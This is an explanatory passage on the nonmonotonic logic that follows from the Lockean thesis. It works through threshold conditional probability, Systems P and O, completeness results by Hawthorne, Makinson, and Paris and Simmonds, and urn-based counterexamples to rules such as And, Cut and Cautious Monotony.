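# Belief as high conditional probability: the nonmonotonic logic of the Lockean thesis

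## How a threshold on conditional probability yields a logic of belief

The Lockean thesis is a principle in epistemology that connects two ways of describing what a person thinks. The first is all or nothing, so she believes that the last train has gone, disbelieves it, or has no opinion. The second comes in degrees, so she might be 80 per cent confident that it has gone. According to the thesis, it is rational for her to believe something exactly when it is rational for her to be confident enough in it.

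The Lockean thesis, combined with the standard account of how confidence should change with new evidence, yields a logic that determines what a person should believe when she learns something. Unlike in the logic used in mathematics, learning more can require her to give up a conclusion she had already drawn. Logicians call such systems nonmonotonic, and many of them expect any sensible one to follow a well-known list of rules. The logic of the Lockean thesis breaks several of these rules, and philosophers and logicians disagree about whether that counts against the thesis or against the rules.

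### Credence and learning

A credence is a degree of confidence, a number between 0 and 1, that obeys the laws of probability. A proposition that cannot be false has credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences, so the credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Probabilism is the view that a rational person's degrees of confidence obey these laws.

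Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, 42 red, 33 green and 25 blue, and someone draws one at random. An observer who knows this and nothing else about the draw has credence 0.42 that the ball is red, 0.33 that it is green and 0.25 that it is blue, so her credence that it is not blue is 0.75. P(A) is her credence in A, and ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or".

Conditional probability measures how likely one thing is, assuming another. P(B given A) is P(A∧B) divided by P(A). The probability that the ball is green given that it is not red is 0.33 divided by 0.58, or about 0.57. Removing the red balls and counting the rest gives the same result, since 33 of the remaining 58 balls are green.

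Under conditionalisation, when the observer learns A, her new credence in each proposition B should be her old P(B given A). Eva's *The Logic of Conditional Belief* treats this as the one privileged learning rule for people whose credences are probabilities. The rule applies only if A is everything she learns. If a friend peeks at the ball and says "not red", and the observer knows that this friend only ever comments on blue balls, she also learns that the ball is blue. Conditionalisation preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining possibilities, so the ratio of green to blue is still 33 to 25 after red is ruled out.

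### Where belief begins

In 1992 the American philosopher Richard Foley gave the name "the Lockean thesis" to the claim that a person can rationally believe something exactly when she can rationally be confident enough of it. The name refers to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who hinted at the thesis when he held that assent, like probability, has degrees. Locke's scale, as given in the Gifford Lectures' *Degrees of Assent*, runs from "full confidence and assurance, quite down to conjecture, doubt and distrust", but the passage doesn't specify where on the scale belief begins.

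Foley also made the stronger claim that believing a proposition is just being sufficiently confident of it. Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, separates this claim about what belief is, the Threshold View, from the Lockean thesis itself, which concerns only when belief is rational. Philosophers who take belief and confidence to be two different attitudes with different roles typically reject both claims.

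The thesis says that high credence is necessary for rational belief and that it is sufficient, and critics tend to attack these two claims separately. The more familiar objections are to sufficiency, and they come from the lottery paradox and from what Silva calls the problem of merely statistical evidence. Some philosophers hold that statistics, however lopsided, never justify belief unless they come with something more, such as perception, memory or a good explanation. The urn is about as pure a case of statistical evidence as possible, so anyone who accepts this objection will deny that the observer should believe anything about the colour of the ball, whatever her credence. A defender of the thesis has to say that some credence, such as 0.75 or 0.99, is enough.

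The Lockean thesis can be made precise with a threshold t, so that a person should believe A exactly when P(A) is at least t. The threshold is usually set above 1/2 and below 1, and Eva gives a reason for each limit. If it were 1/2 or lower, someone about to toss a fair coin should believe both that it will land heads and that it will land tails. A threshold above 1/2 prevents this, because the probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1. A threshold of 1 would restrict belief to what is certain, but people rationally believe many things that are not certain, such as Eva's example that it is now raining somewhere in Cornwall. A few philosophers do accept a threshold of 1. There is no agreed value within the usual limits, and Silva notes a further dispute over whether one value serves in every context.

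With a threshold of 0.6, the observer should believe that the ball is not blue (0.75) and that it is not green (0.67). Disbelieving a proposition means believing its negation, so at this threshold she disbelieves any proposition in which her credence is 0.4 or less. She therefore disbelieves "blue" and "green", but she neither believes nor disbelieves "red", because her credence in it is 0.42.

### Believing on a condition

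The Ramsey test extends the thesis from what she believes now to conditional beliefs, those of the form "if A, then B". The test is named after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, though Eva notes that scholars dispute what he meant. In Robert Stalnaker's well-known 1968 formulation, you add A hypothetically to your beliefs, adjust the others as far as consistency requires, and see whether B then holds. In the version relevant here, it is rational to believe "if A, then B" exactly when it would be rational to believe B on learning A.

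By the Ramsey test, the observer should believe "if A, B" exactly when she should believe B on learning A. By conditionalisation, her credence in B on learning A would be P(B given A). By the Lockean thesis, she should then believe B exactly when that credence is at least t. So she should believe "if A, B" exactly when P(B given A) is at least t.

We write A |~ B for this relation and read it as "on learning A, believe B". With a threshold of 0.6, ¬green |~ red holds for the urn, because 42 of the 67 balls that are not green are red, which is about 0.63. But ¬blue |~ red does not hold, because only 42 of the 75 balls that are not blue are red, which is 0.56. The relation describes the observer's present conditional beliefs and her plans for changing her mind.

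Suppose A is "the ball is yellow". Her credence in A is 0, so P(B given A) has no value, because computing it would mean dividing by zero. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, adopts the usual remedy, which is to let A |~ B hold for every B whenever P(A) is 0. Here, then, A |~ B holds when P(B given A) is at least t, or when P(A) is 0. (Mierzewski requires a probability strictly above t, which makes a difference only when a probability is exactly t.) A hypothesis with credence 0 therefore behaves like a contradiction in classical logic, in that everything follows from it. Because a contradiction follows from A only if P(A) is 0, "on learning A, believe a contradiction" marks A as something the person has ruled out altogether. Eva instead considers conditionals only where A is not known to be false.

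A |~ B differs from belief in the "material conditional" ¬A∨B, the proposition that either A is false or B is true, though the two are easy to confuse. With a threshold of 0.6, the observer believes "either the ball is not blue, or it is green", which has credence 0.75 because it is true of exactly the balls that are not blue. Yet her credence in "green" given "blue" is 0. The disjunction has high credence only because blue balls are scarce. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, draw the same distinction with penguins. Since birds normally fly, a bird is normally either not a penguin or a flier, but it doesn't follow that penguins normally fly.

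The failure of A |~ B is also weaker than A |~ ¬B. At a threshold of 0.6, the observer accepts neither "if the ball is not red, it is green" (0.57) nor "if the ball is not red, it is not green" (0.43). She has no opinion on whether a ball that is not red is green, and Eva argues that any account of conditional belief must allow for this.

### Losing a conclusion

Deductive consequence is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. A consequence relation is nonmonotonic when an extra premise can remove a conclusion, as happens in everyday reasoning. In the stock example, which Kraus and colleagues use, someone learns that Tweety is a bird and infers that Tweety flies. When she learns that Tweety is a penguin, she takes the inference back, though she still thinks that most birds fly and that Tweety is a bird.

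The urn example proves that the threshold relation is nonmonotonic. Here are the observer's credences before and after she learns that the ball is not red, with the attitudes that a threshold of 0.6 assigns to them.

| Proposition | At the start | After learning "not red" |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.42, no opinion | 0, disbelief |
| green | 0.33, disbelief | 33/58, about 0.57, no opinion |
| blue | 0.25, disbelief | 25/58, about 0.43, no opinion |
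| not red | 0.58, no opinion | 1, belief |
| not green | 0.67, belief | 25/58, about 0.43, no opinion |
| not blue | 0.75, belief | 33/58, about 0.57, no opinion |

At first she believed that the ball was not blue. Most of the probability of that belief came from the red balls, and when they were ruled out, it dropped just below the threshold. She also lost her belief that the ball was not green. What she learned contradicted neither belief, and each could still be true.

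Hawthorne (1986), in *A Semantic Approach to Non-Monotonic Entailments*, described conditional probability as "the oldest and most widely respected example of non-monotonic inference". But researchers first tried in the 1980s to say what nonmonotonic systems have in common besides their lack of monotonicity.

### Rules for a nonmonotonic relation

A rule of inference for |~ has the form "if |~ holds between certain propositions, it also holds between certain others". Monotony, for example, is the rule that if A |~ C, then A∧B |~ C. Each combination of credences and threshold has its own |~. This is an instance of a general point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains, following David Makinson and Peter Gärdenfors: a policy for changing beliefs gives a separate consequence relation for each initial state of belief. A rule belongs to the logic of the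 Lockean thesis only if all of the relations given by credences and thresholds satisfy it, so a single counterexample refutes it, as the urn above refutes Monotony.

Kraus and colleagues looked for rules that could hold without Monotony. They read A |~ B as "if A, normally B", rather than in terms of credences, and modelled it by ranking possible situations from more to less normal. B follows from A when B is true in all the most normal situations in which A is true. Their central system, System P, consists of six rules.

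- Reflexivity: A |~ A. On learning something, believe it.
- Left Equivalence: if A and B are logically equivalent and A |~ C, then B |~ C. What follows from a premise depends on its meaning, whatever its wording.
- Right Weakening: if A |~ B and B logically entails C, then A |~ C. Someone who believes B on learning A should also believe whatever B entails.
- Cut: if A |~ B and A∧B |~ C, then A |~ C. If A is reason enough to believe B, and A and B together are reason enough to believe C, then A by itself is reason enough to believe C.
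- Cautious Monotony: if A |~ B and A |~ C, then A∧B |~ C. Learning something that one already expected removes no conclusions.
- Or: if A |~ C and B |~ C, then A∨B |~ C. If C is to be believed on learning A, and also on learning B, then it is to be believed on learning merely that one of them is true.

The first three are hard to object to. The others are substantive, and Kraus and colleagues argue for them partly with an example about a racehorse. Suppose someone tells you that they expect rain tonight, and that if it rains, Fireball should normally win tomorrow. You would surely conclude that they expect Fireball to win, which is an instance of Cut. If they instead tell you that they expect rain and expect Fireball to win, you would conclude that they expect Fireball to win even if it does rain, which is an instance of Cautious Monotony. Together, the two rules imply that if A |~ B, then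 A and A∧B have exactly the same consequences, so learning something one already expected does not change what one expects.

Cut is based on the idea that a plausible conclusion is as secure as the assumptions it rests on, so that no confidence is lost along a chain of reasoning. Kraus and colleagues admit that one might well think the opposite. They also point out that both Cut and Cautious Monotony fail if A |~ B means that P(B given A) exceeds some fixed number below 1. They stay with systems that keep the rules because plenty of interesting ones do.

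Kraus and colleagues support Or with the example of a party. If John comes, the evening will normally be great, and the same goes for Cathy, so on hearing that at least one of them is coming, one should be tempted to join in. They also raise a difficulty, which arises if A |~ B is read as "if A is all I know, it is sensible to suppose B". A person may not normally get to know whether A is true, so that finding out either way would be a sign of something unusual. She might then accept C on finding out A, and also on finding out ¬A, but "A or ¬A" tells her nothing and so gives her no reason to accept C. Kraus and colleagues answer that the premises in this example are really "I know A" and "I know ¬A", and that no one would expect Or to take us from those to "I know that A or ¬A".

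The six rules imply a seventh, And: if A |~ B and A |~ C, then A |~ B∧C.

1. From A |~ B and A |~ C, Cautious Monotony gives A∧B |~ C.
2. A∧B∧C entails B∧C, so Reflexivity and Right Weakening give A∧B∧C |~ B∧C.
3. Cut, applied to steps 1 and 2, gives A∧B |~ B∧C.
4. Cut again, with A |~ B, gives A |~ B∧C.

By the same derivation, a relation that satisfies Reflexivity and Right Weakening but not And must violate Cut or Cautious Monotony. Lehmann and Magidor's *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* instead includes And among the six rules of System P and derives Cut from them. The two lists are equivalent. Right Weakening cannot replace And, because it covers only what a single belief entails, not what two beliefs entail together.

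According to Giordano, Gliozzi and colleagues, in *Analytic Tableaux Calculi for KLM Logics of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, researchers widely accept these properties as the "conservative core" of default reasoning, in which one assumes the normal case until told otherwise. Lehmann and Magidor defended the thesis that any reasonable system of inference also satisfies Rational Monotony: if A |~ C and not A |~ ¬B, then A∧B |~ C. One should keep a conclusion after learning anything that one had not already expected to be false.

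Rational Monotony is much stronger than Cautious Monotony. Cautious Monotony lets one keep a conclusion after learning something one expected, and Rational Monotony also lets one keep it after learning something on which one had no opinion. In an example from Giordano and colleagues, adults typically work, and it is not the case that adults are typically unmarried. Rational Monotony then allows the inference that married adults typically work. System P does not, because the premises don't include that adults are typically married. Unlike the other seven rules, Rational Monotony has a premise that a certain belief is absent.

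### Beliefs without numbers

The AGM theory of belief revision studies the same changes of mind without using probabilities. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes it as the dominant theory in its field. AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains everything its members jointly entail. No one's actual beliefs are like that, and the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading the set as what a person is committed to believing. The theory describes three operations on the set. Contraction removes a sentence and enough others that the rest no longer entail it. Expansion adds a sentence and everything that then follows, and removes nothing. Revision adds a sentence while keeping the set consistent, and the standard method is to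 contract by the sentence's negation and then expand by the sentence. Postulates specify how each operation should behave. Revision determines what to believe on learning A, so it too yields a relation A |~ B, which can be compared with the threshold relation rule by rule.

### What the threshold throws away

Conditional probability obeys exact laws. For instance, P(B∧C given A) always equals P(B given A) multiplied by P(C given A∧B), so any two of these numbers determine the third, unless finding it requires dividing by zero. The threshold relation records only whether each number is high enough, so a threshold of 0.6 does not distinguish 0.61 from 0.99. Hawthorne and Makinson (2007), in *The quantitative/qualitative watershed for rules of uncertain inference*, found that rules of inference take different forms depending on whether a relation comes from numbers, as the threshold relation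 does, or from a purely qualitative source, such as the ranking of situations by normality that gave rise to System P. Which laws of probability survive as rules of inference when we know only whether each number was high enough?

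## The rules that hold at every threshold, and whether they are all of them

Some philosophers and logicians accept the threshold relation as it is and ask which rules it obeys, even if some familiar ones fail. This approach builds on the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg presented in 1959. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, each ticket has a probability of 0.999999 of losing. A person whose threshold is no higher than that should believe of each ticket that it will lose, but she should not believe that they will all lose, because she knows that one will win. Kyburg concluded that rational belief does not obey the rule And, and he called the insistence that it must "conjunctivitis".

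Kyburg concluded that the rule And is unreliable when conclusions are uncertain. In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) asks which rules are reliable in that case. James Hawthorne proposed an answer for the threshold relation in 1996, a list of six rules called System O, which he and Makinson studied together in 2007.

### System O

A rule is sound if every threshold relation obeys it, whatever the credences and threshold. Hawthorne allows any threshold above 0 and up to 1, a wider range than the Lockean thesis needs. The rules are easier to check if we write the condition for A |~ B as P(A∧B) ≥ t × P(A). When P(A) is positive, this is equivalent to P(B given A) ≥ t. When P(A) is 0, both sides are 0 and the condition holds, so it covers the special case too.

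System O shares three rules with System P. Reflexivity holds because P(A given A) is 1. Left Equivalence holds because equivalent propositions have the same probabilities. Right Weakening holds because, if B entails C, P(C given A) is at least P(B given A). System O's other three rules are weaker versions of Cautious Monotony, Or and And.

**Very Cautious Monotony** is the rule that if A |~ B∧C, then A∧B |~ C. P(C given A∧B) equals P(B∧C given A) divided by P(B given A). Since the divisor is at most 1, P(C given A∧B) is at least as high as P(B∧C given A) and meets any threshold that it meets. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 that it will rain tonight, and credence 0.63 that it will rain tonight and Fireball will win tomorrow. If she learns that it has rained, her credence that Fireball will win becomes 0.63/0.7, or 0.9. Cautious Monotony requires only separate beliefs in B and in C, which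 a person can hold without believing B∧C.

**Weak Or.** If A∧B |~ C and A∧¬B |~ C, then A |~ C. The rule holds because P(C given A) is an average of P(C given A∧B) and P(C given A∧¬B), weighted by P(B given A) and P(¬B given A). If both of the averaged probabilities are at least t, so is P(C given A). Suppose a ball comes from one of two urns, one with 62 per cent red balls and the other with 70 per cent. The probability of red is between 0.62 and 0.70, so a person with a threshold of 0.6 can believe that the ball is red without knowing how likely each urn is.

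**Weak And: if A |~ B and A∧¬C |~ C, then A |~ B∧C.** If P(A∧¬C) is above 0, then P(C given A∧¬C) is 0, which is below every threshold. The premise A∧¬C |~ C can therefore hold only if P(A∧¬C) is 0, which makes C certain given A. Adding C to B then leaves the probability unchanged, so P(B∧C given A) equals P(B given A). *A Utility Based Evaluation* states this premise more plainly as A∧¬C |~ ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. Weak And thus lets an agent conjoin an uncertain belief with a certainty, but not with another uncertain belief.

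### What follows from the six rules

Weak Or implies an exclusive version of Or: if A and B cannot both be true, and A |~ C and B |~ C, then A∨B |~ C. The formula (A∨B)∧A is equivalent to A and, since B excludes A, (A∨B)∧¬A is equivalent to B. Left Equivalence therefore turns the two premises into (A∨B)∧A |~ C and (A∨B)∧¬A |~ C, and Weak Or gives A∨B |~ C. The exclusive version also implies Weak Or, because A∧B and A∧¬B exclude each other and their disjunction is equivalent to A. Makinson's list of rules for System O has the exclusive version where Hawthorne's has Weak Or.

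A second consequence connects conditional belief with belief in a material conditional: if A∧B |~ C, then A |~ ¬B∨C.

1. From A∧B |~ C, Right Weakening gives A∧B |~ ¬B∨C.
2. Reflexivity and Right Weakening give A∧¬B |~ ¬B∨C.
3. Weak Or gives A |~ ¬B∨C.

The converse fails, as the earlier case of "either the ball is not blue, or it is green" shows.

System O is close to System P. If we add And to System O, we can use this second consequence to derive, in a few lines, the three rules of System P that System O lacks.

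- Cautious Monotony: from A |~ B and A |~ C, And gives A |~ B∧C, and Very Cautious Monotony gives A∧B |~ C.
- Cut: from A∧B |~ C we have A |~ ¬B∨C. And combines this with A |~ B, and since B and ¬B∨C together entail C, Right Weakening gives A |~ C.
- Or: A |~ C is equivalent to (A∨B)∧A |~ C, which gives A∨B |~ ¬A∨C. In the same way, B |~ C gives A∨B |~ ¬B∨C. Reflexivity gives A∨B |~ A∨B. And combines the three conclusions, which together entail C.

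In a chapter of Hansson's collection *David Makinson on Classical Methods for Non-Classical Problems* (2014), Hawthorne calls the rule And the watershed between System O and System P. Someone who wants to keep any part of System P that System O lacks has to either accept And or explain why she doesn't.

System O also has a practical advantage over System P. However long the derivation, the conclusion is at least as probable as the least probable premise. Suppose one premise has a conditional probability of only 0.7 and the rest have 0.95 or more. All the premises reach a threshold of 0.7, and the rules are sound at every threshold, so the conclusion also has a conditional probability of at least 0.7. *A Utility Based Evaluation* uses this guarantee to give each conclusion a lower bound equal to the lowest of the bounds on its premises.

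### A sound rule of a different kind

All the rules of Systems O and P are Horn rules. A Horn rule has premises of the form A |~ B and a single conclusion of the same form, sometimes with a logical side condition, such as that A and B exclude each other. Rational Monotony is not a Horn rule because it has a negative premise.

The threshold relation also obeys Negation Rationality, by which if A |~ C, then A∧B |~ C or A∧¬B |~ C. This is not a Horn rule, because its conclusion offers two alternatives. The proof is again that P(C given A) is a weighted average, here of P(C given A∧B) and P(C given A∧¬B), so if both were below t, P(C given A) would be too. So if a person believes something and then asks a yes-or-no question, at least one of the two answers leaves her belief in place. For example, the observer of the urn believes that the ball is not blue. If she asks whether it is red, the answer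 "no" removes that belief, but the answer "yes" preserves it, because a red ball is not blue.

Negation Rationality cannot be derived in System O. Makinson proves this by combining two sets of credences, say Ann's and Bob's. Let A |~ C hold for the pair when it holds for each of them. If the premises of a sound Horn rule hold for the pair, they hold for each person, so the conclusion also holds for each person and therefore for the pair. So the pair obeys every sound Horn rule, including those of System O.

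Now suppose that the threshold is 0.6 and that Ann and Bob both think B as likely as not. Ann has credence 0.9 in C if B is true and 0.3 if it is false, and Bob has these the other way round. Each has credence 0.6 in C, so they both believe it. On learning B, Bob gives it up, and on learning ¬B, Ann does. Neither answer preserves the shared belief, so the pair breaks Negation Rationality. (The same example shows that a group whose members all obey the Lockean thesis need not, in what they agree on, behave like a single person who obeys it.)

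The proofs so far have used little of probability theory. Makinson shows that four properties of P are enough for System O and Negation Rationality together:

- a contradiction has probability 0;
- a proposition is at least as probable as anything that entails it;
- adding an exclusive alternative with probability 0 changes nothing;
- if A and B exclude each other, P(C given A∨B) lies between P(C given A) and P(C given B).

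None of these rules involves adding probabilities. They hold even for a function that assigns 0 to contradictions and the same positive number to everything else, which is not a probability function. With that function, A |~ B holds whenever A and B are compatible.

Makinson also asks which of the rules would be reasonable for someone who reasons without numbers. He tries reading A |~ B as "the cases of A in which B is true are a large part of the cases of A". On that reading, he finds Right Weakening, Very Cautious Monotony and Weak And eminently reasonable, but Negation Rationality and the exclusive version of Or as questionable as before. The last two rules depend on the weighted average, so they are unsurprisingly harder to motivate without it.

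### Are there any more?

System O is complete if every sound rule of the relevant kind follows from it. It isn't complete for rules in general, because Negation Rationality is sound but doesn't follow from it. Hawthorne and Makinson showed that it isn't complete for Horn rules either, if they are allowed infinitely many premises.

Hawthorne gives a simple example. Suppose that B₁, B₂, B₃, … is an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive propositions, and that A |~ Bᵢ for every i. Then A |~ ⊥. If P(A) were positive, each Bᵢ would have a probability of at least t given A, and however small t is, enough of these probabilities would add up to more than 1. So P(A) must be 0. But no finite derivation can reach this conclusion, because it could use only finitely many of the premises, say n. With a threshold of 1/n and n equally likely alternatives, all n premises hold and A |~ ⊥ does not.

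That left Horn rules with finitely many premises, the kind that logicians usually care about. Hawthorne and Makinson proved that System P yields every sound rule of this kind. The reason is a theorem of Ernest Adams, reported by Makinson, that System P yields exactly the rules whose conclusion gets as close to certainty as one likes if the premises are close enough to certainty. A rule that is sound at every threshold has this property because, for example, if its premises have a probability of at least 0.99, so does its conclusion.

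Any sound rule missing from System O therefore had to be derivable in System P. The obvious candidates, Cut, Cautious Monotony and Or, are all unsound, and Hawthorne and Makinson tried others without success. They conjectured that System O yields every sound Horn rule with finitely many premises.

In early 2008 the Manchester mathematicians Jeff Paris and Richard Simmonds wrote to them with a refutation. *O Is Not Enough* (Paris and Simmonds 2009) proves that no finite list of Horn rules is complete for the threshold relation, and it specifies an infinite list that is.

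### A rule that System O misses

One of the rules they found is Or with an extra premise. The threshold relation violates Or itself. In the example of John, Cathy and the party, the evenings when both come count towards both premises, and the great evenings may be concentrated among them. But the conclusion follows if we add the premise that the evening will also be great when exactly one of them comes. In symbols, if A |~ C, B |~ C and (A∧¬B)∨(B∧¬A) |~ C, then A∨B |~ C.

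To prove it, we divide the evenings when someone comes into three kinds: only John comes, only Cathy comes, or both come. We then write each premise in the form P(A∧B) ≥ t × P(A) and add the three inequalities. Because each kind of evening falls under exactly two of the three premises, the sum shows that twice the probability that someone comes and the evening is great is at least t times twice the probability that someone comes. Halving both sides gives the conclusion.

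Makinson states the rule more symmetrically. If A, B and C exclude one another, and A∨B |~ D, A∨C |~ D and B∨C |~ D, then A∨B∨C |~ D. System O can combine premises only when their antecedents exclude each other, and any two of these three antecedents overlap. This suggests that System O cannot derive the rule, but proving it requires a relation that obeys System O and breaks the rule. Paris and Simmonds proved it with advanced mathematics, including non-standard integers. Makinson later found an elementary proof that uses only six possibilities, which can be read as the outcomes of rolling a die.

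We can define a relation between sets of outcomes without using probabilities. A |~ X holds if every outcome in A is also in X. It also holds if there are two odd numbers in both A and X such that each outcome in A but not in X comes directly after one of them. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4} |~ odd, since 1 and 3 are odd and the exceptions, 2 and 4, come directly after them.

The relation obeys System O. Reflexivity, Left Equivalence and Right Weakening are immediate. The others take a little more work.

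- Very Cautious Monotony: suppose A |~ X∧Y. Narrowing A down to A∧X removes no outcome that is in both X and Y, so the two odd numbers remain. It introduces no new exceptions either.
- Weak And: A∧¬Y |~ Y cannot hold because of two odd numbers, since they would have to be both in Y and outside it. So it holds only if A∧¬Y is empty. Then all of A is in Y, and requiring Y as well as X adds no exceptions.
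- Or for exclusive premises, which can replace Weak Or: suppose A |~ X and B |~ X, where A and B have no outcome in common. If both needed two odd numbers, they would share one, because a die has only three. So at least one of the two sets lies entirely within X, and merging it with the other adds no exceptions.

Let A be {1, 2}, B be {3, 4} and C be {5, 6}, and let D be "odd". The union of any two of these sets supports D, just as {1, 2, 3, 4} does. The whole die doesn't, because it has three exceptions (2, 4 and 6) and two odd numbers account for only two of them. The relation obeys System O but breaks the rule, so the rule doesn't follow from System O.

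### Testing a rule by weighing its premises

In the proof of the party rule, we added up the premises with equal weights. Paris and Simmonds showed that every sound rule has a proof of this general kind. Atserias, Balcázar and Piceno (2015) develop a version of Paris and Simmonds's method in *Relative Entailment Among Probabilistic Implications*.

For a threshold t, let the score of A |~ B be 1 − t if A and B are both true, −t if A is true and B is false, and 0 if A is false. This is the net gain from a bet on B that costs t, pays 1 if B is true, and is refunded if A is false. The expected score is P(A∧B) − t × P(A), so A |~ B holds exactly when the expected score is not negative.

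A rule is sound at threshold t if and only if its premises can be given non-negative weights such that, in every possible situation, the weighted sum of the premises' scores is no higher than the conclusion's score. Such weights are sufficient because if every premise has a non-negative expected score, so does the weighted sum, and the conclusion's expected score is at least as high. By the duality theorem of linear programming, they are also necessary, so a rule without such weights always has a counterexample.

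A weight of 1 on the single premise is enough for Very Cautious Monotony. Weak Or needs a weight of 1 on each premise, and the party rule needs 1/2 on each. For Weak And, the premise A |~ B gets a weight of 1, but the premise A∧¬C |~ C needs a weight of at least 1/t. This is because when A and B are true and C is false, A |~ B scores 1 − t and the conclusion scores −t. The other premise, which also scores −t, must therefore lower the total by at least 1.

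This gives a mechanical test for any rule at any threshold, since there are only finitely many situations to compare, but it doesn't provide an intelligible list of the sound rules. Hawthorne notes that it is hard to know what the rules from Paris and Simmonds's procedure will look like without generating them one at a time.

### Hawthorne's longer list

After hearing from Paris and Simmonds, Hawthorne and Makinson looked for a pattern in the rules that System O had missed, and noticed that the known examples resembled the exclusive version of Or. Suppose five propositions exclude one another. If learning each disjunction of four of them is reason to believe X, then learning the disjunction of all five is reason to believe X. The proof is the same as before: each proposition appears in four of the five premises, so a weight of 1/4 on each premise is enough. There is a similar rule for every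 number of propositions from three upwards. Hawthorne adds them all to System O and calls the result O+.

He derives further rules from these. Suppose the disjunction of any two of four exclusive propositions supports X. The symmetrical form of the party rule shows that the disjunction of any three supports X, and the next rule in the series shows that the disjunction of all four does.

Hawthorne proves the new rules sound without using weights, by deriving them from System O plus Negation Rationality, a combination he calls System Q. Suppose that A, B and C are exclusive propositions and that A∨B |~ D, A∨C |~ D and B∨C |~ D. Negation Rationality, applied to A∨B |~ D, gives either A |~ D or B |~ D. If A |~ D, the exclusive version of Or combines it with B∨C |~ D to give A∨B∨C |~ D. If B |~ D, the same rule combines it with A∨C |~ D to give the same conclusion. Negation Rationality is not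 itself a Horn rule, but adding it to System O produces infinitely many new Horn rules, which Hawthorne and Makinson had not realised in 2007.

Hawthorne left open whether O+ yields every sound Horn rule with finitely many premises, and whether System Q does if O+ does not. O+ accounts for every example that he knew of from Paris and Simmonds's procedure. All of his new rules have equal weights in the test, but the test also allows unequal weights. For example, let A, B, C and D exclude one another, and suppose that A∨B, A∨C, A∨D and B∨C∨D each support X. Then A∨B∨C∨D supports X. The weights are 1/3 on each of the three premises that contain A and 2/3 on the fourth.

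System Q also yields this rule. If A |~ X holds, it combines with B∨C∨D |~ X to give the conclusion. Otherwise, Negation Rationality applied to the three pairs gives B |~ X, C |~ X and D |~ X, and the last two combine with A∨B |~ X to give the same result. Whether O+ yields the rule is an instance of Hawthorne's open question, and rules with unequal weights are a natural place to look for a valid rule that O+ does not yield.

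### Extra rules for higher thresholds

All the rules so far hold at every threshold above 0. In the urn, the rarest colour, blue, has a probability of 0.25. With a threshold of 0.25, A |~ B therefore holds whenever A and B are compatible, so the observer "believes" that the ball is red, that it is green and that it is blue. No one would call this belief, but a rule is sound in Hawthorne's sense only if it holds even at thresholds this low. Someone whose threshold is above 1/2 should therefore expect to obey some rules that are not in System O, O+ or System Q.

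At any threshold above 1/2, if A |~ B and A |~ ¬B, then A |~ ⊥, because both premises can hold only if P(A) is 0. Hawthorne's general version is that at any threshold above 1/n, if A supports each of n mutually exclusive propositions, then A |~ ⊥. For any given threshold, one of these finite rules can replace the rule with infinitely many premises.

Other rules of this kind are less obvious. Atserias and colleagues study rules about data, such as "most people who bought bread and milk also bought eggs", in which only conjunctions of positive features may appear. One of their results, in the notation used here, is that if A |~ B∧C and A |~ B∧D, then A∧C∧D |~ B, provided that the threshold is at least 1/2. Their illustration comes from records of the people on board the *Titanic*. At a threshold of 0.7, members of the crew were adults who died, and members of the crew were men who died. It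 follows that adult men in the crew died, in the sense that at least 70 per cent of them did. (In fact every member of the crew was an adult, so here the premise about men would have been enough.)

In the test with weights, each premise gets a weight of 1/2. If A, C and D are true, the weighted sum equals the conclusion's score, whether or not B is true. The threshold matters when A, B and C are true and D is false. One premise then scores 1 − t and the other −t, for a weighted sum of (1 − 2t)/2. The conclusion scores 0, so the sum must not be positive, which requires t to be at least 1/2.

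There is a counterexample at a threshold of 0.4. Suppose that, given A, exactly two of B, C and D are true: B and C with probability 0.4, B and D with probability 0.4, and C and D with probability 0.2. Both premises hold, but B is certainly false given A, C and D.

For this restricted language, Atserias and colleagues fully answer the completeness question. At low thresholds, a set of premises yields only what some single premise in it yields alone. At high thresholds, they can tell whether a conclusion follows by checking which features appear where in the premises and conclusion. For thresholds in between, they show how to find the exact threshold, if there is one, at which a given set of premises begins to yield a given conclusion. Since the language has no negation or disjunction, their answer doesn't settle Hawthorne's question about O+.

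Fixing the threshold also helps when the beliefs are not conditional. *Probabilistic consequence relations* (Égré and Ripley 2024) describes earlier work by Paris on arguments whose premises and conclusions are ordinary propositions. Such an argument is valid if the probability of its conclusion reaches the threshold whenever the probabilities of all its premises do. Paris found a complete set of rules for each rational threshold.

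## The rules a threshold breaks, and how much probability each can lose

System O omits And, Cut, Cautious Monotony and Or, and has no counterpart of Rational Monotony, because each of the five fails for some threshold relation. A counterexample shows that a rule can fail, but whether the rule is still usable depends on how far below the threshold the probability of its conclusion can drop. For four of the five, elementary probability theory gives a limit on that drop.

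### Five counterexamples

For the urn with 42 red, 33 green and 25 blue balls, a threshold of 0.6 breaks four of the rules. The observer believes that the ball is not green (0.67) and that it is not blue (0.75). By And, she should also believe that it is neither, and so is red. But her credence in "red" is 0.42, so she thinks the conjunction of these two beliefs is more likely false than true.

Cut fails on the same numbers. She believes "not green" at 0.67, and if she learned it, she would believe "red" at 0.63. By Cut, she should therefore already believe "red". Both probabilities clear the threshold, but the probability that both claims are true is 0.67 times 0.63, which is again 0.42, below the threshold.

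For Cautious Monotony, suppose she learns that the ball is not blue. She expected that, so by the rule she should lose no conclusions. But 33 of the 75 remaining balls are green, so her credence in "not green" drops from 0.67 to 0.56 and she stops believing it. If she had learned "not green" instead, she would have kept "not blue", at 0.63. In both cases only the red balls support the other belief, but learning "not green" rules out 33 balls and learning "not blue" rules out only 25.

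Rational Monotony fails when she learns "not red" and stops believing "not blue", whose probability is now 0.57. She had no opinion about whether the ball was red, so the rule requires her to keep that belief. Any failure of Cautious Monotony is also a failure of Rational Monotony, because with a threshold above 1/2, nobody who believes B on learning A also believes ¬B, unless she has ruled A out altogether.

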